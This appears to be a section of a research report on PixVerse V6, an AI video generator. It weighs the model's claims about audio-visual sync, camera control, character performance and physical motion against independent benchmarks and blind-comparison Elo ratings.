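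The difference in speed also looks modest outside the developers' laboratory. *SynthForensics* (2026), a set of generated videos for testing deepfake detectors, reports average run times of 2.5 minutes per video for MagiHuman and 3.5 for LTX-2.3. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the design, because the models also differ in size and training data, and MagiHuman specializes in people. A fair test would require training both designs on the same clips.

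### How exact the timing has to be

At 24 frames a second, one frame lasts 1,000 / 24 ≈ 42 milliseconds. *Relative timing of sound and vision for broadcasting* (1998), a standard from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, draws on tests of how much timing error between sound and picture viewers will tolerate. The table converts the standard's average limits into frames.

| Limit | Sound too early | Sound too late |
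|---|---|---|
| Viewers notice the error | 45 ms (1.1 frames) | 125 ms (3.0 frames) |
| Viewers no longer accept it | 90 ms (2.2 frames) | 185 ms (4.4 frames) |

Suppose an actor's lips open for the "p" of "please" exactly two seconds into a clip that runs at 24 frames per second. The average viewer notices if the sound comes two frames (83 milliseconds) early, at 1.917 seconds, but not if it comes two frames late, at 2.083 seconds.

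This is because late sound is normal in nature, as TV Technology's *ATSC Recommends AV Sync Rules* explains. Light from a hammer blow 40 metres away arrives almost at once, while the sound takes about 117 milliseconds, so nobody hears the blow before seeing it. Film has a tighter rule than television because later equipment can add further delays. An ITU standard for film allows an error of only half a frame in either direction, according to TV Technology's *Managing lip sync*.

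A joint model therefore has to place speech within about one frame of the matching picture if the speech might come early. The picture latent's time steps are coarser than this, at about four frames each in Ovi, so the values at each position have to encode the movement within those four frames, and the decoder has to recover it.

### The sound switch in V6

If V6 generates picture and sound simultaneously, as PixVerse says, it is one of these joint models, with either one stream or two branches. In PixVerse's API, generate_audio_switch turns sound on or off. In *Pixverse v6*, Cloudflare's guide for developers using the model on its platform, the setting is called generate_audio and is on by default. Sound raises the price per second of video.

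Cloudflare lists no separate controls for speech, effects and music, and no way to upload a recording, so users have to specify the sound in the prompt. PixVerse advises them to describe the sounds they want rather than rely on the model to infer them. Its example for a car scene includes a roaring engine and tyres hitting gravel.

The switch offers a simple way to test the claim that V6 generates sound and picture "simultaneously". A customer could generate the same prompt twice with the same seed, once with sound and once without. The pictures should be identical if V6 adds sound afterwards, but differ at least slightly if sound influences the picture during generation. A difference would not prove the claim, since PixVerse might use another version of the model for silent clips, but identical pictures would be strong evidence against it.

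Earlier PixVerse models also had native audio. PixVerse's comparison of V6 and V5.6 shows that V5.6 offered sound at a separate price, and researchers had tested the sound of V5.5 before that. V6 may have improved the sound, but PixVerse's only evidence is a few demonstration clips. In one, a bee flies through a house at high speed, and the company judged that the buzzing matched the flight. Another has dialogue in Japanese. PixVerse did not measure the timing in either clip, and it advises users to check multilingual dialogue before using it in a campaign.

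### Two controlled tests from 2026

AVGen-Bench, from April, has 235 prompts for uses such as advertisements, cooking lessons and physics experiments. About 44 per cent call for speech and 88 per cent for environmental sounds or effects. Zhou and colleagues tested 12 systems, mostly with 720p clips of about ten seconds. Specialized programs measured timing and transcribed speech and musical notes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then checked the transcripts against the prompt.

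The table shows the sound results, with systems ordered by total score, which also covers the picture. Lower is better in the two timing columns, and speech and music are scored from 0 to 100. In rows with a plus sign, one model made a picture or silent video and another completed it.

| System | Sound offset (seconds) | Lip error (frames) | Speech | Musical pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 0.21 | 2.4 | 94.5 | 3.1 |
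| Veo 3.1 Quality | 0.24 | 3.6 | 96.1 | 5.0 |
| Sora 2 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 88.6 | 7.8 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.30 | 4.3 | 89.3 | 1.8 |
| Seedance 1.5 pro | 0.26 | 3.4 | 93.5 | 1.9 |
| Kling 2.6 | 0.21 | 2.3 | 89.6 | 5.0 |
| LTX-2.3 | 0.36 | 2.0 | 86.7 | 1.4 |
| NanoBanana2 + MOVA | 0.44 | 2.7 | 82.5 | 0.6 |
| LTX-2 | 0.23 | 4.8 | 87.1 | 5.8 |
| Emu3.5 + MOVA | 0.38 | 4.8 | 81.7 | 0.6 |
| Wan 2.2 + HunyuanVideo-Foley | 0.23 | 5.4 | 53.4 | 3.4 |
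| Ovi | 0.37 | 5.4 | 76.5 | 11.3 |

The best average lip error is 2.0 frames, or 83 milliseconds at 24 frames a second. Viewers would notice that if the voice came early but probably not if it came late. The worst average is 5.4 frames, or 225 milliseconds, which is beyond the ITU's limit of acceptance whether the voice is early or late. The general sound offsets are all above 200 milliseconds, but they include the measuring program's mistakes, so they are more useful for comparing systems than for judging them against a broadcasting standard.

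Matching speech to lip movements and timing sound effects seem to be separate skills. LTX-2.3 has much better lip timing than its predecessor LTX-2 but a larger overall offset between sound and picture. Wan 2.2 with HunyuanVideo-Foley, the one pipeline that dubs a finished silent video, also did better on general timing than on speech. It timed its sounds as well as most joint models but had the lowest speech score and nearly the largest lip error. Wei and colleagues had also used HunyuanVideo-Foley, which specializes in sound effects, when they found dubbing inadequate for multi-shot video.

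The music scores are too low to rank the models. Ovi, which came last overall, had the highest pitch score, at 11 out of 100. Human experts agreed only weakly with one another on this measure, and their ratings matched the automatic scores less closely than on any other measure. For speech, the automatic scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' ratings.

*ORAV* (2026), a benchmark from September, has 380 tasks of a harder kind, each with two to ten references. For example, a user might supply a photograph of a person, a video of a basketball dunk and a recording of a voice, and ask for that person to make that dunk and then say a new sentence in that voice. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra compared the systems in pairs and chose the better result, partly using notes from a Gemini model that was given only the sound. It judged each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties.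 On a sample of 38 tasks, its choices matched those of human experts in 86 per cent of the cases where both had a preference.

The win rates below are estimates of how often a system would beat a randomly chosen rival. The speech and music columns cover tasks that include a speech or music reference, but their win rates are still based on judgments of the whole clip.

| System | Win rate, all tasks | With speech | With music | Word errors |
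|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 68% | 68% | 77% | 6% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 63% | 60% | 51% | 16% |
| MiniMax H3 | 54% | 74% | 40% | 18% |
| Wan 3.0 | 35% | 41% | 40% | 112% |
| Kling 3 Omni | 30% | 8% | 42% | 178% |

The word error rate can exceed 100 per cent because extra words count as errors. Seedance 2.5 followed the script far more accurately than MiniMax H3, but MiniMax won more of the speech tasks. Its voices were closer to the reference recordings, which may have helped. Kling had the closest match because it kept the reference recording itself. The testers' interface had no input for a voice recording, so they had supplied it as the soundtrack of a video. Wan 3.0 also replayed the original recording in 9 of the 78 speech tasks with usable observations. A high score for voice similarity can therefore mean that the model copied a recording instead of speaking the new script.

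### What the tests of V5.5 suggest about V6

Neither AVGen-Bench nor ORAV included a PixVerse model. Two other tests included V5.5, and they seem to disagree about its timing.

Cao and colleagues ran 15 systems on 500 long prompts. V5.5 had the smallest offset between sound and picture, at 0.66 seconds, compared with 0.68 for Veo 3.1 and 0.81 for Sora 2. It also came first for speech quality, as estimated by a program that predicts listeners' ratings. But it scored only 34 out of 100 for realistic sound, below Veo 3.1 at 50 and all four pipelines that dubbed a silent video, which scored 35 to 42. It followed instructions about sound better than those pipelines, scoring 53 against their 36 to 40. V5.5 came twelfth when results were averaged over sound and picture.

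The realism scores may be unreliable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned them, and it differed from human raters more on realistic sound than on anything else in the test. Some of the benchmark's creators also work for Kuaishou, which makes the rival model Kling.

*BRITE* (Tilak, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 prompts for impossible scenes, such as a cat that barks at a postman. The scenes are meant to keep a model from succeeding by repeating what usually happens in its training videos. Two people watched every clip and answered yes-or-no questions about it, for example whether there was a barking sound and whether it came while the cat was visibly barking.

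| System | Correct sound | Sound in sync |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 3 Max | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| PixVerse V5.5 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

V5.5 came last for synchronization in BRITE. This is compatible with the result from Cao and colleagues if the model's main weakness was the choice of sound. A model that often leaves out a requested sound, such as a bark, will also fail many of BRITE's timing questions, because a missing sound can't be in sync. The program that Cao and colleagues used measures the offset of whatever sound is present, even if it is the wrong one. The comparison in BRITE was also slightly unequal, since V5.5 ran at 540p and its rivals at 720p. Each system had only one attempt per prompt.

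V6 came two releases after V5.5, and PixVerse may have fixed this weakness. Apart from viewers' votes, no public test seems to have measured V6's sound, so the V5.5 results mainly suggest what a customer should check. The most useful check is whether the video includes every sound in the prompt, before looking closely at the lips. Anyone who needs particular notes will probably have to add the music separately, because all 12 systems in AVGen-Bench failed to produce the requested notes.

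## Camera movement, acting and physical motion

PixVerse's remaining claims about the picture are mostly about how the camera moves within a shot, how characters act, and how bodies and objects behave when they touch. Researchers have measured these abilities in other models, including PixVerse's V5.5, but no one seems to have independently tested them in V6. The only direct evidence is PixVerse's review of three of its own clips.

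### The main camera moves

Camera control means that the user decides which way the camera moves, how fast, how far and when. *CamChoreo* (2026), a study of shots that combine several moves, distinguishes the moves largely by how near and far objects shift in the picture:

| Move | What the camera does | What happens in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Pan | Turns left or right on the spot | Near and far objects shift sideways together |
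| Tilt | Turns up or down on the spot | Near and far objects shift up or down together |
| Zoom | Stays still while the lens changes focal length | Everything grows or shrinks by the same factor |
| Dolly | Travels forwards or backwards | Near objects change size faster than far ones |
| Truck | Travels sideways | Near objects slide past far ones |
| Arc | Circles a subject | The background turns behind the subject |
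| Follow | Travels with a moving subject | The subject stays in view while its surroundings pass |

"Tracking shot" usually means a shot in which the camera follows a subject, though film-makers also use the term for other shots in which the camera travels. Near objects shift relative to far ones only when the camera changes position. This effect, called parallax, is the best clue to whether the camera has travelled or just turned or zoomed.

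Zooming in and moving forward both enlarge the subject, so it is easy to confuse them. Take a point that is *X* metres to the side of the camera's line of sight and *Z* metres in front of the camera. With a lens of focal length *f*, the point appears at this distance from the centre of the picture:

*p* = *f* · *X* / *Z*

*When Left Is Right?* (2026) derives how fast the point moves outwards in each case. If the focal length grows at the rate *f′*, or the camera moves forward at speed *v*, the results are

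zoom: speed = (*f′* / *f*) · *p*

forward movement: speed = (*v* / *Z*) · *p*

The factor *f′* / *f* is the same for every point in the scene, while *v* / *Z* is smaller for points farther away. Suppose a woman stands 2 metres from the camera and a wall is 10 metres away. Doubling the focal length makes both appear twice as large. Moving the camera 1 metre forward also doubles the woman's apparent size, since she is half as far away, but the wall grows by only 11 per cent (10 / 9).

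Combining the moves gives the "dolly zoom", which film-makers use to suggest vertigo. If the camera moves back to 4 metres from the woman while the focal length doubles, she stays the same size in the frame. The wall is now 12 metres away and appears 1.67 times as large as before, so it seems to grow behind her.

If everything in view is equally far away, as with a poster that fills the frame, zooming in and moving the camera forward can look identical for a moment. Software has trouble even with ordinary scenes. *Natural Language Camera Movement Understanding* (2026) found that vision-language models, which describe pictures and video in words, struggle to distinguish zooms from dolly moves and mistake moving objects for a moving camera. Developers use such models to caption training videos and grade generated ones. A video generator trained on captions with these errors will probably repeat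 them, and an automatic grader may not detect them.

### Control by words

V6 takes its camera instructions from the prompt. PixVerse lists pans, tilts, zooms, tracking and follow shots among the moves V6 can make, and its product page adds push-ins, orbits, handheld shots and aerial views. One of its example prompts describes a smart speaker on a desk while "the camera slowly pushes in from the left". This wording sets a direction and a rough speed but leaves the model to determine how far the camera travels and where it stops.

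A model can also fail to follow a camera instruction. *OmniCamera* (2026) describes a system that accepts camera instructions either in words or as an exact path. In its developers' tests of instructions in words, the system was 92.4 per cent accurate, compared with 31.4 per cent for a general version of Alibaba's Wan and 19.3 per cent for the older AnimateDiff. V6 is newer than Wan and AnimateDiff and may do much better, but the Wan result shows that a general model can make a coherent video and still get most camera moves wrong.

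*Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance's report on its model of the same name, includes ratings for more recent models. ByteDance wrote the test with media experts, and specialists from advertising and game production gave the subjective ratings. Scores run from 1 to 5, and ByteDance counts 3 or more as usable. The table shows the text-to-video results.

| Category and criterion | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 | Veo 3.1 | Sora 2 Pro | Seedance 1.5 pro |
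|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced camera movement: motion quality | 3.77 | 3.23 | 2.80 | 2.58 | 2.31 |
| Advanced camera movement: follows the prompt | 3.46 | 2.85 | 2.40 | 2.50 | 2.77 |
| Special camera shots: motion quality | 3.92 | 3.08 | 2.64 | 2.75 | 2.08 |
| Special camera shots: follows the prompt | 3.00 | 2.62 | 2.27 | 2.75 | 2.46 |
| Physical feedback: motion quality | 3.46 | 3.00 | 2.83 | 2.69 | 1.69 |
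| Emotion and expression: motion quality | 4.00 | 3.64 | 3.00 | 2.93 | 2.64 |

On special camera shots, Seedance 2.0 scored almost a point lower for following the prompt than for motion quality. Its camera often moved well but not as the prompt required. A smooth V6 demonstration clip shows only motion quality unless viewers can compare it with a precise prompt.

ByteDance rated its own model, Seedance 2.0, which came first in nearly every category. Seedance 2.0 also came first in the independent multi-shot test by Wei and colleagues, so its lead is probably real, but the size of the lead is less certain. The published percentages are consistent with 326 Seedance 2.0 clips across 30 categories, or about 11 per category, so a gap of a few tenths in any one category means little. The comparison includes no PixVerse model.

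### Control by an exact path

The alternative to words is to give the model the camera's position and orientation for every frame. A camera path is a list of such positions, and the main difficulty is to turn it into something a video network can use. A common method describes the ray along which light would reach each pixel. *CamPilot* (2026) sets out the calculation. For the pixel in column *u* and row *v*, the direction of the ray is

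*d* = *R* *K*⁻¹ (*u*, *v*, 1)ᵀ

*K* describes the lens, and its inverse turns the pixel's place in the picture into a direction relative to the camera. *R* then rotates that direction to match the way the camera is facing. (CamPilot's version of the formula also adds the camera's position, which gives a point on the ray instead of its direction.) After scaling *d* to length 1, the system combines it with the camera's position *o* to get six numbers:

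ray = (*o* × *d*, *d*)

The symbol × stands for the cross product. These six numbers, called a Plücker embedding, identify a line in space. The last three give its direction, and the first three change when the line shifts sideways. The example below follows a single pixel, to the right of the picture's centre, as the camera makes different moves from the same starting point.

| Camera | *o* × *d* | *d* |
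|---|---|---|
| At the start | (0, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
| 1 metre further forward | (0, 0.6, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
| 1 metre further right | (0, −0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
| At the start, with the focal length doubled | (0, 0, 0) | (0.35, 0, 0.94) |

Moving the camera forward changes the first three numbers and zooming changes the last three, so the network gets clearly different inputs for two moves that might be confused in a caption.

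*WorldCam* (2026), which generates explorable game worlds, shows how the numbers enter the network. The system first converts the player's actions into camera positions and then into rays. Since one position in the latent covers several frames, it joins the ray values of those frames together. With four frames per latent position, that makes 4 × 6 = 24 numbers. A small network *c* translates them into the main network's internal format, and the system adds the result after each self-attention layer:

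features ← features + *c*(rays)

During training, the network sees videos together with their camera paths and learns what the picture should look like from each position.

The network may still drift from the path. *Taming Camera-Controlled Video Generation with Verifiable Geometry Reward* (2025) adds a training stage to correct this. The model makes several videos from the same first picture, prompt and path. A separate 3D program estimates how the camera moved in each one, and the video receives a reward *r* for how well this matches the request. The method then defines two new sets of probabilities:

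*p*(good) ∝ *r* · *p*(old)

*p*(bad) ∝ (1 − *r*) · *p*(old)

If two equally likely videos earn rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, the first makes up 75 per cent of the good set and 12.5 per cent of the bad set, while the second makes up 25 per cent and 87.5 per cent. Training moves the model towards the good set and away from the bad set, and another term in the training objective keeps it close to its earlier behaviour.

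Even an exact camera path does not fully determine the result. *DualCamCtrl* (2025) found that models with ray inputs could follow the same path differently in different scenes, with unintended rotations and inconsistent parallax. The rays describe the camera but not its distance from the objects. Moving forward a metre changes the view of a face 2 metres away far more than the view of a mountain, so the network also has to estimate depth. DualCamCtrl therefore generates depth along with the picture.

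V6 does not appear to accept a camera path. *Pixverse Pixverse V6 Text To Video*, a guide from WaveSpeed AI, which sells access to the model, lists settings such as length, resolution and sound, but none for the camera. It tells users to describe the camera style in the prompt. GMI Cloud, another provider, lists only one setting related to the camera, the multi-clip switch. The closest substitute for a camera path is probably the first-and-last-frame mode, which leaves the route between the two pictures to the model.

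### The "20+ lens controls"

According to several articles, V6 has more than 20 cinematic lens controls. WaveSpeed AI's *PixVerse V6 Just Dropped* (2026) used the phrase at launch. Tech Jack Solutions attributed the claim to PixVerse's announcement and mentioned focal length adjustments and depth simulation. *pixverse v6*, a guide from the reseller ImagineArt, also lists aperture, chromatic aberration (coloured fringes) and vignetting (dark corners).

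PixVerse's press release, V6 documentation and product page do not make this claim. ImagineArt's guide is also unreliable on simpler points. It says V6 videos are 5 to 10 seconds long and have no sound, but PixVerse's specification contradicts both statements.

The number probably comes from an older feature. PixVerse's *What is Camera?* describes a tab on the company's website that offers "20+ camera movement templates" for animating a picture. Its example files have dates from April 2025 in their names, eleven months before V6. PixVerse's *API Parameter Description* lists a matching setting, camera_movement, which has 20 possible values and works only with V4 and V4.5. Runware's *PixVerse V4* lists 21 values for that model.

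These templates are ready-made camera moves, such as a whip pan, a crane shot and a dolly zoom named "hitchcock". *AKiRa Augmentation Kit on Rays for Optical Video Generation* (Wang, 2025) presents a system that lets users set lens properties directly, with separate controls for focal length, lens distortion, aperture and focus. V6 users can instead request a blurred background or a wide-angle look in the text prompt.

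PixVerse's older templates also use "zoom" loosely. The API's smooth_zoom_in template appears on the website as "Smooth Push In", described as the camera slowly approaching the subject. That is a dolly move by the definitions above. If V6 inherited this usage, the word "zoom" in a prompt could produce either a zoom or a dolly move. Users who want a specific move can describe the result, for example "the camera moves forward between the chairs, which slide out of the frame, while the window behind them barely grows".

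### Character performance

In a good character performance, the character remains the same person throughout the clip, and their expression and gestures fit the scene. A clip can meet one of these requirements without meeting the other. *LPM 1.0* (2026), which presents a model for conversational characters, counts gaze, posture, tiny facial movements, and aspects of timing such as breath and hesitation as part of a performance.

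A model can keep a face consistent by hardly moving it. *BEACON* (2026) tested this with 640 videos, ten for each combination of eight people and eight emotions. Two systems designed to preserve a person's identity, Stand-In and ConsisID, tended to produce neutral behaviour. Stand-In's videos were closer to real footage of the person looking neutral than to real footage of the person showing the prompted emotion, whatever that emotion was.

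Stand-In scored higher than BEACON's own system on the usual measure of facial similarity, but the result reversed when the researchers compared each video with a picture of the same person showing the intended emotion. A video can therefore score well on the usual measure even if the face is blank. PixVerse claims that V6 has improved both facial consistency and expression, so a test would have to measure them separately.

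*EmoTrace-Bench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested emotional expression in 12 models, none of them from PixVerse. The researchers wrote 448 prompts for eight emotions, each in a weak and a strong version, and generated 5,376 videos. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without giving it the prompts, to label whether the emotion was present in each video and how strong it was. On a separate set of 224 videos, its labels for whether the emotion was present matched the final human labels 90 per cent of the time.

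The table shows a selection of the models and the average for all 12, in per cent.

| Model | Correct emotion | Correct emotion and strength | Contentment | Fear | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 87.0 | 54.2 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 75.0 |
| Veo 3.1 | 84.8 | 55.1 | 94.6 | 82.1 | 73.2 |
| Wan 3.0 | 79.9 | 52.0 | 92.9 | 78.6 | 53.6 |
| Kling 3.0 | 73.2 | 44.2 | 89.3 | 66.1 | 62.5 |
| MiniMax H3 | 67.9 | 45.1 | 87.5 | 51.8 | 46.4 |
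| LongCat-Video | 49.3 | 29.9 | 87.5 | 16.1 | 12.5 |
| Average of 12 models | 69.7 | 45.5 | 85.9 | 59.8 | 52.2 |

Even the weakest model portrays contentment well, but only the better ones do the same for anger and fear. None of them reliably conveys how strong an emotion should be. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of prompts that differed only in the strength of the emotion, and the models got both versions right in just 10 to 30 per cent of pairs. They rarely reversed the two, but much more often the "slightly afraid" and "terrified" versions looked equally afraid.

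Some of the team work for Kuaishou's Kling, but Kling 3.0 came only sixth, so the test does not seem to favour it.

Adding the character's reaction to a prompt that described only a scene raised the share of fully correct videos by 45 percentage points on average. A facial expression added more than a gesture. But a prompt that specified everything from the face to the lighting did only two points better than one that only named the emotion. PixVerse's advice to write literal physical descriptions is sound for V6 users if they start with the face, but they may gain little by describing much more.

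### Contact, weight and collisions

Physical motion is how things move and respond to contact. A foot should stay where it lands until the person lifts it, a heavy object should be slow to start and stop, and a struck object should move in a way that fits the blow. A clip can break these rules even if every frame looks like a photograph.

Some of the errors are easy to check. An object that falls from height *h* takes √(2*h* / *g*) seconds to land, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. A cup that slides off a table 75 centimetres high should therefore hit the floor after 0.39 seconds (about nine frames at 24 frames a second), and will seem to float if it takes twenty frames.

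*HumanScore* (2026) is the independent test closest to V6, because it includes PixVerse's V5.5. Researchers at Stanford and Peking University chose 51 activities, such as ballet and parkour, and wrote a gentle and an intense prompt for each. Every prompt specified one person, fully visible, in front of a fixed camera. The researchers then used software to reconstruct the person's skeleton and body surface from each video and check for six kinds of error.

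For five of the six, the score for a video combines how often an error occurs, how severe it is and how long it lasts:

score = 100 × (1 − 0.5 *F* − 0.3 *S* − 0.2 *P*)

*F* is the share of frames with the error, *S* is its average severity in those frames from 0 to 1, and *P* is the longest unbroken run of bad frames as a share of the video. Suppose an elbow bends too far in 24 of 120 frames, with an average severity of 0.4 and a longest run of 12 frames. Then *F* is 0.2, *P* is 0.1, and the score is 100 × (1 − 0.10 − 0.12 − 0.02) = 76.

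| Measure | PixVerse V5.5 | Best of 13 models | Real videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra limbs | 82.9 | 96.1 | 100 |
| Constant bone length | 91.0 | 94.9 | 92.0 |
| Joints within human range | 72.4 | 86.8 | 99.9 |
| Body parts do not pass through each other | 85.9 | 90.3 | 89.1 |
| Possible speeds | 96.1 | 97.1 | 97.7 |
| Smooth motion | 98.3 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Overall | 87.8 | 92.6 | 96.2 |

V5.5 came fifth. Its people moved almost as smoothly as real ones, but it had the third-lowest score for joints and the fourth-lowest for extra limbs. A casual viewer might well call such motion natural, because the movement is smooth and the faults are in the poses. The overall rank is less certain than this pattern, because the next model, Hailuo 02, was only 0.3 points behind and changing the measurement settings can shift scores by up to two points. On two measures, the best model outscored real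 videos, which reflects errors in reconstructing a body from a single camera.

If V6 improved human movement over V5.5, the improvement should appear mainly in the limbs and joints. But HumanScore would not reveal better contact or weight. The researchers tried to measure whether feet and hands made proper contact with surfaces, but dropped the measure because its results were unreliable.

*PVBench* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) measured objects as well as people. The researchers generated ten-second videos from 600 prompts with six models. Where possible, programs estimated quantities such as position, size and speed, and checked them against physical laws. For example, if a ball rolling at 2 metres a second hits an identical ball at rest, their velocities along that line must still add up to 2 metres a second afterwards. If both balls roll on at 2 metres a second, their total momentum has doubled,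 which violates conservation of momentum.

The table gives the text-to-video scores out of 100. "Mechanics" covers stability, forces, momentum and energy.

| Model | Follows the prompt | Visual quality | Movement through space | Mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 92.2 | 68.4 | 55.6 | 30.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | 88.0 | 55.4 | 51.5 | 25.3 |
| Wan 2.1 | 64.8 | 63.4 | 55.3 | 24.8 |
| LingBot-Video | 72.8 | 58.0 | 51.1 | 22.5 |
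| Wan 2.2 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 52.9 | 20.5 |
| SANA-Video 2.0 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 52.2 | 18.7 |

Visual quality was a poor guide to mechanics in this test, which did not include any PixVerse model. Wan 2.2 nearly matched Seedance 2.5 on visual quality but had the second-lowest score for mechanics, while MiniMax H3 had the lowest visual quality and the second-highest score for mechanics. Chen and colleagues set the scoring thresholds by hand, so the low scores do not mean that 70 per cent or more of the physics was wrong. The order of the models and the differences between columns are more informative.

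### PixVerse's three clips

PixVerse tested V6 on its own website in March 2026, aiming for 15-second clips at 1080p. It chose three difficult scenes and judged them by eye on criteria such as character identity, camera stability and visible errors.

| Clip | What it was meant to stress | What PixVerse observed | Limit PixVerse stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A male fox demon smiles at a girl and they talk in Japanese | Keeping ears, tail and face the same while showing emotion and speaking | The ears stayed recognizable, the tail moved smoothly, and the voices sounded gentle and surprised as requested | One clip does not show that every such prompt will work first time |
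| A bee's-eye flight at high speed from the sun into a house | Fast camera movement, a distorted view and a change of light | Table corners and cabinets stayed readable, and the light changed smoothly | The company did not measure the distortion |
| A giant armoured ape runs through a collapsing city | Keeping the main subject clear amid smoke, debris and camera shake | The ape stayed in the centre, and debris reacted to its impact on the ground | Chaotic scenes may need several attempts, especially for exact choreography |

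PixVerse calls the review qualitative and says it is not a study of how often V6 succeeds. It advises readers who run their own tests to record every retry, but does not say how many attempts its own clips took. That number could greatly change what the clips show about V6's reliability. If V6 made a good clip in half of all attempts, the chance of getting good clips of three scenes would be 12.5 per cent with one attempt per scene and about 82 per cent with up to four.

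The review also has no clips from V5.6 made with the same prompts, so it cannot show that V6 is better than its predecessor at anything. *Seedance 2.0* does make that kind of comparison for ByteDance's models. It reports that the score for motion in scenes with physical feedback rose from 1.69 for the old model to 3.46 for the new one, though ByteDance was rating its own products.

The bee clip is reasonable evidence that V6 can keep a room consistent during a fast camera flight. It is weak evidence of camera control, because the prompt did not specify a route. The improvement in camera accuracy that PixVerse announced is therefore unproven. PixVerse also admitted at launch that V6 still needed work on precise direction in complex scenes and consistency across large changes of space, which are the most demanding uses.

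The fox demon clip supports the narrower claim that V6 can keep an unusual character recognizable while the character speaks and smiles. The clip tests only gentleness and mild surprise, and the results from Wang and colleagues suggest that anger, fear and small differences in emotional strength would have been much harder. Testing PixVerse's claim that emotion now holds more reliably through scene changes would require a clip with cuts, generated by both V6 and V5.6.

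The evidence for better collisions is the weakest. Smoke, sparks and camera shake hide contact errors in the ape clip, and viewers have never seen a real ape the size of a building, so they might not notice if it moved too fast for its size. A body 20 metres tall takes about 2 seconds to fall its own height, compared with 0.6 seconds for a body of 2 metres. PixVerse found the ape's weight convincing but did not measure any of its movements. A clip of two billiard balls colliding on a plain table would have been a better test.

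Researchers could settle part of the question with little work by running HumanScore's 102 prompts on V6, since the results for V5.5 already exist. To test the camera, they could target the weaknesses PixVerse admits with a prompt in which the bee leaves the kitchen, turns left into the hall, circles a lamp and flies back. Anyone could then check whether the bee turned left and whether the kitchen was still the same. *FilmBench* (2026), a newer benchmark based on professional film-making standards, might also cover such shots, but no FilmBench score for V6 is known.

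## What viewers preferred in blind comparisons

Laboratory tests of V6 are lacking, but many people have compared its clips with those of rival models in arenas, where a viewer watches two generated videos without knowing which model made which and picks the one they prefer. Most of the results for V6 come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes rankings. They show how V6 compares with V5.6 and with its competitors, and can be used to check PixVerse's claim that V6 ranked second in the world.

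### One comparison, step by step

According to Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, each prompt on the company's current boards belongs to one of ten use cases, such as advertising or social media, and one of ten capabilities, such as camera control or lip sync. The board for text-to-video with sound has 1,000 prompts. For each comparison, the system picks a combination of use case and capability at random, with each combination equally likely, and then draws a random prompt from it.

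Where possible, every model generates a ten-second widescreen video at 1080p and 24 frames a second. The seed is also fixed for models that accept one, so nobody can pick the best of several attempts. PixVerse's own demonstration clips could have been picked that way.

The viewer then gets two videos made from the same prompt by different models and can switch between them in a single player. The system hides the model names, assigns left and right at random, and sets both soundtracks to the same loudness so that a model can't win by being louder. Short hints direct the viewer's attention to what the prompt was written to test. The viewer can vote only after each video has played for at least eight seconds. On the boards with sound, the company asks viewers to wear headphones and judge the sound as well.

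The viewer votes once, for the video they prefer. About one in five comparisons is a check where people strongly agree on the answer. If a viewer fails these checks, the company throws out all their votes from that session.

These are the rules as of December 2026. V6's results come from earlier leaderboards, at least two of which counted votes from ordinary users of the site.

### From votes to win rates

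Artificial Analysis fits the ratings to all the votes at once, using a standard method called the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each video model a strength *s* and assumes that model A beats model B with probability

*P*(A beats B) = *s_A* / (*s_A* + *s_B*)

The fit finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Suppose A wins 75 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. A is then 3 times as strong as B, and B is 1.5 times as strong as C. That makes A 4.5 times as strong as C, so A should win 4.5 / 5.5, or about 82 per cent, of votes against C, even if nobody has compared the two. The method relies on one number being enough to describe each model. If C is very good at things A does badly, the prediction will be inaccurate.

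The Elo scale, which comes from chess, expresses these strengths as ratings:

rating = 400 · log₁₀(*s*) + constant

With *d* as A's rating minus B's, the first formula becomes

expected win rate of A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Equal ratings give 50 per cent. A lead of 100 points gives 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 per cent.

The constant is arbitrary, because adding 50 points to every rating changes none of the gaps. A board therefore sets one reference model at 1,000 and rates the others relative to it. Only gaps between models on the same board are meaningful, because a model can score 1,066 on one board and 1,024 on another simply because the boards use different reference models.

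### V6 with its sound on

In June 2026, V6 ranked 14th of 23 models on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, with a rating of 1,066 ± 9 based on 6,631 samples. The reference model was ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 pro. The win rates below are calculated with the rating formula.

| Opponent | Rating | V6's lead | Expected win rate for V6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 1,211 | −145 | 30% |
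| HappyHorse-1.0 | 1,211 | −145 | 30% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni (1080p) | 1,099 | −33 | 45% |
| Veo 3.1 | 1,094 | −28 | 46% |
| Sora 2 Pro | 1,072 | −6 | 49% |
| Wan 2.6 | 1,029 | +37 | 55% |
| Seedance 1.5 pro | 1,000 | +66 | 59% |
| LTX-2.3 Fast | 976 | +90 | 63% |
| PixVerse V5.6 | 947 | +119 | 66% |

V6 should beat V5.6 in about two votes out of three, which is the clearest independent sign that it is better than its predecessor. Against Seedance 2.0, V6 should win an estimated 30 per cent of votes, or between 29 and 31 per cent allowing for V6's margin of error. Seedance 2.0 gained this lead with 720p video.

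V6 ranked fourteenth but was only 33 points behind Kling 3.0 Omni in third place, so viewers had no strong preference between V6 and any of the eleven models from third to thirteenth. The top two models were 112 points ahead of third place.

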